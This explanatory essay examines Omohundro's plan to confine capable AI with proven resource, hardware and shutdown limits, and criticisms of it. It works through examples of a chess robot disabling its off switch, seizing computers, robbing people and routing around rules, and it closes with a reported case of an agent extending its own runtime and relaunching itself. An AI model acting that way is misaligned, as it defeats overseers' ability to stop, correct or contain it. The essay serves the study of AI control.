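# Confining a capable AI with limited resources and restrictions: Omohundro's proposal and its weaknesses

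## Why a goal-driven machine would want more resources and fewer limits

One approach to AI safety is to give a capable AI a fixed allowance of hardware, running time, energy or money, and forbid certain actions, such as copying itself or connecting to a network. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed one such proposal between 2011 and 2015. He called it the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy" in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013). Engineers would first build limited systems that they can prove safe, and those systems would help design more powerful and less limited ones.

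Omohundro earned a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and then taught computer science at the University of Illinois. According to the biography on his website, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he later worked as a research scientist at the NEC Research Institute and at Meta, and he now heads Beneficial AI Research. His proposal for limits grew out of his earlier argument, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do great harm because certain harmful actions help with almost any goal. He usually illustrated this with a chess-playing robot.

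### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Its designers have given it no interest in money, power or its own survival. Omohundro asks what the robot would do if it were good at working out the consequences of its actions.

Omohundro begins by arguing that a robot whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. An unplugged robot wins no games, which by its goal is about as bad as an outcome can be. This undermines the assurance roboticists like to give nervous onlookers, that they can always unplug a machine. If a roboticist seems likely to keep trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill that person, because its goal counts only chess games and gives no weight to human life.

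The robot would also want more computing power, which would let it calculate better moves, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that it would have a motive to break into other people's computers and rob banks, since nothing in its goal counts against either crime.

How much a chess robot gains from copying itself depends on how its designers worded the goal. If the goal counts games won by any copy of the program, every copy adds to the total. If it counts good chess played by anyone, copies are still useful as backups, since a fire or power cut in one building would leave the others playing. If it counts only the games the robot plays itself, on its original hardware, the robot gains less from copying and has more reason to guard that machine.

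Finally, suppose the owner tries to reprogram the robot so that it also plays checkers. A robot that divides its time between two games will win less chess. The reprogrammed robot might do very well by its new goals, but the present robot decides whether to cooperate, and it still judges the change by its effect on chess. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro compared this to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person may reject life as an addict even if he might consider himself blissful once he was living it.

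Omohundro says the resulting machine behaves like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". The comparison is a little misleading because the argument doesn't depend on the machine feeling paranoia or anything else. Saying that the robot "wants" more computers is shorthand for the outcome of a calculation.

### Expected utility

The calculation comes from economics, where a rational agent is anything that has preferences among outcomes and beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and that takes the action it expects to serve those preferences best. The definition covers people, companies and machines, and it places no limits on what they prefer, so an agent that cares only about chess can be perfectly rational.

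A utility function expresses the agent's preferences by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the chess robot, the number might be the count of games won. A set of probabilities expresses the agent's beliefs. Omohundro stresses that the two are separate. As the robot learns more about the world, its probabilities change but its utility function stays the same. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends a general form of this idea, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence alone does not ensure better goals.

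An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will bring. It therefore needs a way to compare gambles, and expected utility supplies one. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

Here A is the action, o₁, o₂ and so on are its possible outcomes, P is the probability of each outcome given that action, and U is the utility of each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as one rule, "choose the act with the highest expected utility."

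Suppose the chess robot has time for 100 games and wins 60% of its games on its present computer. If it starts playing at once, it can expect 60 wins. It could instead use the time for ten of those games to look for extra computing time, which would raise its win rate to 80%. The search has a 90% chance of working. The robot can expect 72 wins from the remaining 90 games if the search works and 54 if it fails.

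| Action | Calculation | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Play at once | 100 × 0.6 | 60 |
| Look for more computing time first | (0.9 × 72) + (0.1 × 54) | 70.2 |

The robot seeks computing time, and the same arithmetic gives it a reason to resist being turned off. Suppose there is an even chance that an operator will turn it off after 50 games. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 45 wins, the average of 60 if it stays on and 30 if it is turned off. If it spends the time of five games on disabling the switch, it can expect 57. Neither calculation assigns any value to survival or power except as a means to more wins.

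People often break this rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory predicts human choices badly in many situations. Omohundro accepts this but expects machines to be different, because of a theorem that began with the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It shows that an agent that departs from the rule can lose resources and gain nothing, even by its own standards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Evolution and market competition weed out such mistakes only where a rival is already exploiting them. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own program would have a reason to remove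 the ones nobody has exploited yet.

This argument about where self-improving systems would end up is idealised. The theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two outcomes, but no physical computer can work through every possible future. Omohundro calls reasoning with limited computation the central practical question. The chess robot, though, needs much less than perfect rationality to resist shutdown. It only has to foresee that being switched off means no more chess, and act on that.

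### The basic drives

Omohundro called the recurring subgoals "drives", which *The Basic AI Drives* defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He has grouped them differently over the years, but five matter most for a plan that relies on limits.

- Self-protection. A system has reason to keep running and to keep what it already has. It would strengthen its hardware, store its data in several places, and guard against intruders and against people who try to deceive it.
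- Acquisition. A system has reason to gain computing power, energy, matter, space, money and information, and to gain them early, because it can then use them for longer and rivals cannot take them first. Trade is one method. Theft is another, and a goal that is silent about theft gives no reason to prefer trade.
- Efficiency. A better algorithm costs something once and pays off for as long as the system runs. Carried far enough, this becomes a reason for the system to redesign itself completely.
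- Replication. Copies can do more work than one system, and they make the loss of any single copy less serious.
- Goal preservation. The utility function steers everything the system will do later, so damage to it is worse than damage to any other part.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a single conditional about chess, but the reasoning applies to other goals too. Designing a drug, running a shipping company and searching for a proof all take computation, energy and time. An agent can leave resources it doesn't need idle, so extra resources seldom make its prospects worse and often make them better. Very different goals therefore lead to the same subgoals, and someone who knows nothing about a system's final goal might still predict some of its behaviour.

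Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, where "instrumental" means useful as a step towards something else. His version is more guarded than Omohundro's. He argues that such subgoals would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In his account, an agent has reason to preserve itself if its goal extends some way into the future. An agent that cared only about the next minute would have little use for surviving the week. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people fill in a tax return every year to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

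These drives have exceptions. A system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself, though Omohundro regards such self-defeating goals as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. A system with a very large utility function and very little memory might delete the parts of that function it never expects to use. In a conflict, a system could gain by adding revenge to its goals and letting its opponent see the change, because its threat to retaliate would then be credible. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a more practical exception, in which a system may accept a change to its goals when the likely alternative is worse, as a criminal might agree to rehabilitation to stay out of prison. A system's resistance to change therefore depends partly on what its overseers can credibly do.

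Omohundro recalls that when he presented this argument, some audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that the reasoning held only for evolved creatures. He replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. This addresses the charge of anthropomorphism but leaves open how strongly a given machine pursues a goal. Researchers still dispute whether real AI systems have such drives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the step from useful subgoals to dangerous resistance needs substantial further assumptions, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the experimental evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak.

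### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

Designers can counteract these drives by changing either the probabilities or the utilities in the robot's decision to search for computing time. They can change the probabilities by, for example, locking up the spare computers so that the search will probably fail. If its chance of success falls below one in three, the search yields fewer than 60 expected wins, and the robot does better to play without searching. They can change the utilities by deducting 20 wins for any attempt to get extra computing time. This lowers the value of searching from 70.2 to 50.2, so the robot again chooses to play.

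Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the two approaches the names that many writers now use, capability control and motivation selection. The reading guide *Superintelligence 13* explains capability control as avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *motivation selection method* defines motivation selection as influencing what an AI wants to do.

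Confinement, also called boxing, is a form of capability control that keeps a system in an environment where it can affect the outside only through approved channels. The idea comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson used the term for running an untrusted program so that it cannot leak its user's data. He judged total isolation impractical.

The two approaches can produce the same behaviour on a given day, but for different reasons. With a lock, the robot still ranks 72 wins above 60. It plays because every route it knows to the extra computers is a bad bet, so a better route would change its decision. With the deduction in its utility function, finding a better route makes no difference if the deduction covers it. But writing a deduction that covers every case is hard, and Omohundro warns that simple proposals for safe goals tend to bring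 back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

In 2008 Omohundro told an audience in Memphis that someone might try to stop a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own code. If the change would serve the system's goals, he said, it will treat the barriers "as problems to solve", and it might build other programs to do what it cannot do itself. He thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, and said it would be better to make sure they behave well as they improve. A few years later he made strict limits the first stage of his own safety plan. Whether that plan can work depends on whether limits can hold a system that would do better without them, which is still an open question in his chess robot example.

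## Omohundro's plan: limited systems that help design less limited ones

Omohundro presented his plan in 2011 at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure* (2011), the abstract of that talk, describes the plan as the approach his company, Omai Systems, was taking to its own technology. By 2012 he was calling it "Safe-AI Scaffolding", in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, a chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' book of essays on runaway machine intelligence, *Singularity Hypotheses*.

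Omohundro published a journal article in July 2014 with the same title as his *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012). The article became the journal's most downloaded paper, according to his *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014). Most of the press coverage focused on the dangers of uncontrolled AI, and only some discussed his plan for avoiding them.

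### The arch and its wooden form

In the long run Omohundro wants AI that acts on human values and keeps to laws that other AI systems can enforce. Much of the work this requires has not been done. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what human values are, and attractive theories can go wrong when taken literally. A machine that tried to maximise total well-being might choose a vast population that barely survives over a smaller one whose members are all extremely happy. People working on these questions will probably need help from powerful AI, which they do not yet know how to make safe. Omohundro acknowledged this problem on a 2011 slide, writing "Conundrum: Need AIs to do this!"

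Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, models his plan on how ancient builders made stone arches. A finished arch stands because its stones press against one another, but a half-built one is unstable, so the builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the form once the arch could support itself. In Omohundro's analogy, the finished arch is a world where powerful AI runs on secure computers, with well-understood values and enforceable laws, and the half-built arch is powerful AI without those supports. The wooden form is a series of AI systems too limited to do much harm but capable enough to help build that world.

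The analogy leaves out the difficulty that Omohundro's limited systems have to help design the less limited ones they will support. A mason already knows what the arch will look like before the carpenter cuts any wood.

Omohundro uses a version of the chess robot that robs people at cash machines to explain why he starts with limits instead of better goals. If its designers add a heavy penalty for coming within ten feet of a cash machine, the robot robs people from just outside that distance, because it still has a use for money. If they make stealing wrong, it looks for a way to get money from people that doesn't count as stealing. If they make it wrong to take things by force, it hires someone else to do it. Designers can describe what they want a robot to do far more easily than they can list everything it must not do. A limit on hardware or running time makes much of that list unnecessary,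 because it blocks every scheme that needs a second computer or another week, including schemes the designers didn't foresee.

Omohundro (2011), in *Minds Making Minds*, orders the available methods by when they can be used. Engineers can build provable constraints into a system immediately and choose its preferences in the medium term. Outside forces such as monitoring, policing and social contracts come last. He calls the result of imposing constraints "controlled irrationality". The phrase fits because a system that stops when its time runs out gives up outcomes that would better satisfy its own goal.

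### The safety properties

In his 2011 talk Omohundro listed five properties that engineers should be able to prove about an early system.

The program runs only on specified hardware, which stops it from spreading to other people's computers and keeps it where its engineers can find it. Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, added that an early system should not replicate on its own initiative. Otherwise, it could start many copies of itself on the hardware it is allowed to use.

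**The program uses only specified resources.** Omohundro's 2012 chapter gives the example of a system that may run for a set period on a fixed budget of energy and other resources. A computer can count running time and memory, and a meter can measure electricity. But these limits cover only the resources the engineers list, so a system with a strict energy budget and no budget for money could still spend its owner's savings.

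**The program shuts down reliably in specified conditions.** These might include the end of its allotted time or the press of a switch. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, also recommends a general fallback: a system turns itself off if any measurement of its environment falls outside tight bounds, so engineers don't have to foresee what might go wrong. This suits a program that only computes, because stopping mid-calculation rarely hurts anyone, but it would suit a machine driving a car much less well.

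**The program improves itself only in specified ways.** Without this property, the system could remove the others by rewriting the code that enforces them. In 2008 Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent self-improvement, and this plan allows it but restricts its form. For example, engineers might let a system tune its chess strategy but not change the code that tracks its running time.

**Any computation the program starts has the same properties.** Otherwise, a system confined to one machine could write a helper program without that restriction and send it elsewhere. This requirement addresses a risk Omohundro warned about in 2008. His shorter list, shown at Stanford in 2014, leaves it out, although a system could easily get around the other four properties without it.

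Omohundro thinks such constraints would do much to counteract the basic drives, because they would stop the system from gaining more resources. The system would still have reasons to want more, though, and he warns that this would lead it to look for gaps in the constraints.

### A chess robot with 100 hours

Suppose the chess robot's owner allows it one machine for 100 hours, and engineers prove all five properties. The table shows how these properties apply to some actions the robot might try.

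| Action | Do the properties allow it? |
|---|---|
| Keep playing in hour 101 | No. Its time has run out and it must shut down. |
| Copy itself to a laptop and run there | No. The laptop is not specified hardware. |
| Start a helper program on a rented server | No. Anything it starts must obey the same limits. |
| Rewrite the code that counts the hours | No. Permitted improvements must leave the limits in place. |
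| Find a faster way to search for good moves | Yes, if the engineers permitted that kind of improvement. |
| Pay for a chess tutor | Yes, if the engineers forgot to limit money. |
| Ask its owner for another 100 hours | Yes. |

The robot has good reason to ask. If it plays one game an hour and wins 60% of them, as before, asking takes the time of one game and lowers its expected wins from 60 to 59.4. If the owner agrees, it gets another 100 games and can expect 60 more wins. Asking therefore raises its expected wins if the chance of a yes is above 1%; at 10%, it can expect 65.4. The owner changes the specification himself if he agrees, and the robot stays within it throughout.

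The properties also don't restrict how the robot treats people during its 100 hours. A robot with arms could injure someone without using a second machine or running past its time limit. Partly for this reason, Omohundro wants engineers to severely restrict the surroundings of early systems. His guarantees are most convincing for a program that only solves problems on a computer.

### What the proofs cover

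The people or systems that create a program prove that it keeps to a limit before it runs. They first write a mathematical model of the computer, including its machine language and operating system. They then state the limit exactly, as a specification. Finally, they prove that the program never breaks the limit when it runs on the modeled computer.

No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that engineers don't need one. A civil engineer only has to design one bridge that she can show will carry a 30-ton vehicle, even if she can't predict whether an arbitrary structure would. Omohundro's engineers would likewise choose designs with properties they can prove.

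That choice rules out many systems, including Omohundro's example of an AI that learns human morality by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things and receives rewards for good results. He accepts that such an AI might be safe, but he cannot see how anyone could become sure enough that it is safe to deploy it responsibly. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many of their most capable models, so his objection applies to them too.

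In Omohundro's plan, each system helps to prove the next one safe. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes great ingenuity, and proof checkers are short programs that people can write and inspect themselves. Engineers can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, provided that it passes the checker. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, later developed this point.

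A proof about a program can be exact, but the machine that runs it is physical and can fail, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory. Engineers can therefore prove only that the chance of a violation is below some small number, which they can reduce with redundancy. Omohundro mentions the Univac I, a vacuum-tube computer with two arithmetic units that did every calculation separately so the results could be compared. If each unit makes an error once in a million steps, and the errors are independent, both will go wrong on the same step only once in a trillion steps.

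Redundancy does not help if the design is faulty. Intel wrote off $475 million because its Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly. Omohundro cites the case because Intel began formally verifying its hardware afterwards. But two Pentiums would have agreed on the same wrong answer, and a proof that assumed correct division would not have applied to the real chip.

A model can also be wrong because it omits something. Omohundro, who writes that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on," cites an attack in which one program extracted a secret key from another on the same computer. The programs appeared separate, but they shared a small store of recent instructions, and the activity there revealed the key. A proof based on a model that left out this store could have contained no mistakes and still missed the leak.

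Omohundro came to view existing hardware more favourably. In 2011 he noted that nobody had designed it for accurate formal modelling. In the 2012 chapter he called it "fairly amenable" to such modelling, and in 2013 he thought it was probably good enough for systems that only compute. He expected systems that act in the physical world to be harder.

### From one stage to the next

Omohundro labels the successive systems S1, S2, S3 and so on. S1 runs on ordinary computers and has the safety properties described above. It has several jobs:

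- It helps design new hardware that engineers can model more accurately.
- It helps design a "global immune system" to protect against accidents and malicious AI.
- It helps people build models of human values, and work out a social contract under which AI systems and people would cooperate.
- It helps design S2, and constructs proofs that S2 is safe.

S2 runs on the better hardware, with fewer constraints and stronger guarantees than S1. It improves on S1's designs and then helps design S3. The slide's list ends there with "etc."

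At each step the engineers remove some limits and rely on better proofs instead. S1 is safe mainly because it can do so little, and the proofs only have to show that it stays on its machine and within its budget. S2 can do more, so the engineers need to know more about it before they turn it on. The slides do not give the order in which the limits are removed, but in Omohundro's other texts, early systems work in a severely restricted environment and later ones operate freely in the world.

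This shifts the difficulty from the proof to the specification. "Uses only this machine" is fairly easy to state exactly, unlike "does not harm people." In 2015 Omohundro acknowledged that safety is harder to specify for systems that engage directly with the world, and left his approaches to that problem for later. S1's work on human values is supposed to help. But a proof checker can confirm only that a system meets its specification, not that the specification describes what people want. Somebody has to judge S1's work on values in another way, and limiting S1's hardware does not make its advice more reliable.

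Some recent plans also proceed in stages, but without the proofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which many copies of one AI, Agent N, work with human researchers on the safety of its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers do not share). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the successor, and it joins the work on Agent N+2. As with scaffolding, the hope is that each system only has to manage a small step. The estimate is much harder to check than a proof, because no short program can confirm that the researchers weighed the evidence correctly.

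Researchers have already tried a small version of such a step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours training an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, against ten known kinds of failure. The researchers warn that some failures have no tests because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth testing, and that these could become dangerous in a more capable successor. A staged plan built on proofs has a similar weakness, because engineers can only prove the absence of failures they have thought to specify.

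Even a plan with sound proofs at every stage can build up a sizeable risk. Suppose engineers prove, at each of ten stages, that the chance of a system breaking its limits is at most 1%. The chance of at least one failure is then at most the sum of the ten, which is 10%. If each stage has exactly a 1% chance of failure and the failures are independent, the total is slightly lower:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%

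To keep the total below 1% by the same reasoning, the engineers would need a bound of 0.1% at each stage. Independence is doubtful here because each system helps design the next, so a flaw in S1's work could carry through to S2 and S3. The 10% ceiling holds even without independence, provided the bounds are correct.

Neither figure includes the chance that the engineers' model of the hardware is wrong in some way that matters. If that chance is 5%, the ceiling rises to about 15%. Someone would have to estimate the 5% by judgement, because the proofs assume the model is correct. Omohundro writes that scaffolding could produce powerful technologies "without significant risk along the development path." Whether scaffolding could do so depends on the number of stages, how tight the bounds are at each one, and how far people can trust the models behind them.

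### The cost of limits, and a criticism of the premises

Omohundro admits in the 2012 chapter that limits make a system less useful. A highly constrained system is less powerful than a freer one and cannot respond creatively to unexpected situations. This is hard to avoid because the rules that limit the system also make it safe. For example, a system that turns itself off whenever a reading looks odd will do so for a faulty sensor as well as for a real danger.

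Omohundro proposes a hybrid design to reduce this burden. The system searches freely for good solutions but has some built-in actions, such as switching itself off, that provably meet the safety constraints. He expected such systems to be far more powerful than those of 2012 despite their limits.

The limits become a more serious drawback if someone else builds an AI without them. Omohundro argues that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones "just to maintain parity", because harmful systems can be more aggressive and use what they have more efficiently. Yet his plan relies on limited systems to help design the defences against harmful ones. He compares harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to stop early but can be extremely hard to contain once they have grown. The defenders would therefore have to find a harmful system before it gained many resources, or start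 with far more than it had.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach question the theory behind the plan in a commentary that Eden and colleagues printed after Omohundro's chapter. Omohundro claims that evolution makes creatures more rational. Allen and Wallach reply that nobody could test whether today's squirrels are more rational than their ancestors, and that squirrels still cope badly with roads. They also reject the selfish utility-maximiser of twentieth-century economics as a guide to evolution or economic behaviour, noting that even bacteria cooperate.

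Allen and Wallach argue that Omohundro's chess robot example assumes machines will do something just because they can. They borrow an illustration from Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities but might not have that goal. The criticism is a little unfair, since Omohundro does give the robot a motive. Their doubt that robbery and violence would maximise the robot's expected utility is more convincing. A robot that robs a bank may lose its computer to the police, so a robot that predicts this may do better to keep playing chess.

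Allen and Wallach agree that machines need careful design, but they want designers to start from how moral behaviour evolved in real creatures. Although they do not discuss the safety properties or the stages, their doubts are relevant to the plan. If most goals give a machine little reason to seek more resources, limits will be easy to maintain but less important. Limits matter most if Omohundro is right about the drives, which is also when the system has the most to gain by getting past them.

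## When the system does not share the limit

Omohundro's limits stop a system from gaining resources, but the basic drives still give it a reason to want them. He described this difficulty in *The Basic AI Drives*, three years before he presented his plan, and again in his 2012 chapter.

### Rules that leave the motive in place

In the 2008 paper, Omohundro considers a designer who wants to stop a system from improving itself. The system would look for ways around a lock on its code, so the designer could instead build the restraint into its goals as a "revulsion" at changing its own code. Its utility function would then subtract utility for any such change.

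The system would change its code only to perform better, and it can improve its performance in other ways. It could build a separate, improved system or pay a company to do the difficult calculations. It could also write programs that run on top of its existing code, as an office worker can build a tool in a spreadsheet without altering the spreadsheet software. Omohundro concludes that there are endless ways around internal restrictions "unless they are formulated extremely carefully."

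His later plan attempts that careful formulation. It lets a program start only things that share its safety properties, which rules out an unrestricted improved version of itself. It does not restrict the hired company, because the proof does not cover the company's staff and computers.

The 2012 chapter makes the same point with the robot that robs people at cash machines. Suppose this robot can expect 60 wins without extra money and 70 if it can pay for a tutor. Its designers keep adding rules, and they deduct 30 wins for each rule it breaks. The robot's alternative plans are a little less efficient than simple robbery, so each would bring it a few fewer wins.

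| Plan | Expected wins | Rule the designers add | Expected wins under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob people at the cash machine | 70 | Stay ten feet away from cash machines | 40 |
| Rob people from eleven feet away | 69 | Do not steal money | 39 |
| Take people's jewellery by force and sell it | 68 | Do not take things by force | 38 |
| Hire someone else to take the money | 65 | None yet | 65 |
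| Play without extra money | 60 | None needed | 60 |

Every deduction works as the designers intended. The robot would lose by breaking any of the rules, so it obeys them all and hires a thief, which they don't forbid. Money is still worth up to ten wins to the robot, and it will follow any plan that is worth more than 60 and isn't covered by the rules.

The designers would have an easier job if the robot had an honest way to get the money. If it could enter tournaments for prize money and expect 67 wins, they would only need to forbid the plans worth more than that. The robot would never hire the thief, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

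### A fence, or a wish to obey

Omohundro compares a proven limit to a fence around the system. A system whose goals require something on the other side has a reason to look for gaps, and he suggests it would start with differences between the real hardware and the engineers' mathematical model of it. This makes errors in the model more dangerous than with ordinary software. An ordinary program might run for years before it hit a flaw that the model omits by accident, but a system searching for such flaws could find one much sooner. Engineers who estimate a 5% chance of a significant error in their model therefore also have to consider what the system will be trying to do.

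Omohundro thinks it would be much better to build systems that want to obey their limits. Such a system would have no reason to look for gaps, and might report any it came across. But its obedience is harder to prove. Engineers can prove that an external limit works by showing that the program stops at hour 100 whatever it is calculating. To prove that a system will obey by choice, they have to show that its choices will keep it within the limit, and those choices depend on how well it predicts their effects. He points out that a system may want to obey but not be clever enough to work out how. A chess robot that aims to finish by hour 100 might miss the limit because it starts a calculation that it expects to take ten minutes but that takes more than three hours.

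Expected utility adds another problem, because a deduction works like a price. Suppose a plan would gain the robot five wins but has a 10% chance of breaking a limit, which would cost it 20 wins:

5 − (0.1 × 20) = 3

The robot expects a net gain of three wins, so it takes the risk. The deduction would have to exceed 50 wins to deter it, or 500 if the chance of a violation were only 1%. To guarantee obedience, engineers would need to know the most the robot could gain from a risky plan. They could choose an enormous deduction to be safe, but then the robot might spend its time guarding against remote risks instead of playing chess.

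Omohundro's hybrid design compromises between the two by combining free search with proven built-in actions. In the chess robot, the search might misjudge how long a calculation will take, but a simple timer would still switch the robot off at hour 100. The engineers only need to prove that the timer and the shutdown work. Both are short and do the same thing every time, so nobody has to predict what the search will come up with.

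The built-in shutdown is still an external restriction if the system would do better without it. The chess robot could expect to win more games if it disabled its off switch, and it would have the same kind of incentive to disable a timer. The hybrid therefore works best when the system's goals give it no reason to interfere with the shutdown, which serves as a backup in case the system's judgement fails. Some researchers have tried to remove the incentive by designing agents that would gain nothing outside their box.

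In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) consider programmed restrictions useful for less sophisticated systems but unreliable for very capable ones. The approaches they find most promising for the medium term include confinement and systems that only answer questions. For the long term, they prefer systems that learn human values and designs that resemble the human mind.

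This fits Omohundro's plan, which starts with limits and leaves values for later. But a system that can do all the work he gives to S1, the first in his series, may be too sophisticated for restrictions to be reliable.

### A mathematical model of the drives

These worries matter only if capable systems have reasons to seek resources. Omohundro argued that they do, mostly in words, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned part of his argument into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

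They divide the world into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are open to it. Actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, U₁ is how much the agent values that state, and likewise for the other regions. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could be in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent often will not leave such a region alone, because the region may contain resources useful elsewhere.

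Their main result also covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let u be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and V a result it could get elsewhere with them. Let Δ be the largest difference in utility between any two states of the region, which is the most the agent could lose by disturbing it. If

V > u + Δ

then every best plan takes resources from the region. The theorem assumes that the taking pays for itself, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. It also assumes that the agent can start with resources its main plan leaves idle.

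Suppose the chess robot can win 60 games on its own computer and 72 if it also takes over the machines in a nearby laboratory. If it cares nothing about the laboratory, Δ is zero and it takes them. If disturbing the laboratory could lower its utility by at most five wins' worth, it still takes them, because 72 is more than 65. If the loss could be as high as 20, the condition fails and the theorem does not determine what the robot will do. The formula generalizes the lesson of the cash machines, that a system with a mild objection to taking something will still take it if the gain is large enough.

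Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it gives some regions more weight than others.

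Take two regions of four bits. The agent cares about the first, which reads 0000, and is indifferent to the second, which reads 1010. It burns all four bits of the second region and uses the energy to fill the first with 1s:

| | Region the agent cares about | Region it is indifferent to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 1010 |
| End | 1111 | XXXX |

If the second region has some weight, the agent still changes it, turning bits there into 1s or burning them for energy until at most one 0 is left. If people lived in that region and liked it as 1010, they would lose it either way.

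The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The proofs are useful because they make the assumptions explicit. The model assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every action and always finds the best plan, however hard the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the results may have little bearing on which plans a real, limited program would find. The agent is also not part of the world it acts on, which makes the model awkward for studying self-preservation. The model therefore gives better support for a drive to acquire resources than for a drive to avoid shutdown.

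The model also leaves open whether a limit can hold. In the Bit Universe, a perfect limit would remove some actions from the agent's list, and the agent could not take them however strong its motive. But the theorems imply that the agent has a reason to use any route to more resources that remains on the list, so engineers still have to know whether they have removed every such route.

### Whether the drives depend on the design

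The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore (2014) thinks the argument is about the wrong kind of machine. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he says that Omohundro's drives belong to a design he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge as statements about the world, reasons about them by rules of logic, and has explicit goals with a utility function to maximise. He notes that nobody has built one with general human-level abilities.

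Loosemore contrasts this with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which a very large number of small elements adjust to one another until together they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. No single element holds the goal, so the system's motives depend on a great deal of context. He considers people, of whom he counts about seven billion, to be working examples of such systems.

Loosemore's main objection is that a machine like the chess robot would have to treat its conclusions as infallible. If its programmers told it that robbing banks was a mistake, it would have to carry on anyway. But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Loosemore thinks this contradiction would lead the machine to redesign itself as a swarm system, and he calls Omohundro's whole analysis of drives "moot".

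This objection confuses being wrong about facts with having different goals. The chess robot can doubt any of its beliefs, and use probabilities to represent that doubt, while still caring only about chess. It might abandon a robbery if its programmers convinced it that the police would catch it. But when they tell it that robbery is wrong, they are not correcting its prediction of how many games it will win.

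Loosemore's point about design is stronger. People care about many things at once, and most don't commit crimes to advance a single goal. But people still seek money and power and look for ways around rules that get in their way, so a swarm design might weaken the drives without removing them. Today's language models are a rough test of this. They are neural networks, and nobody writes a utility function into them, so in that respect they are more like Loosemore's swarm systems than Omohundro's robot.

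### What AI agents have done at a limit

An early case is The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out research on its own, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* reports, quoting the company, that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept launching itself, and someone had to step in.

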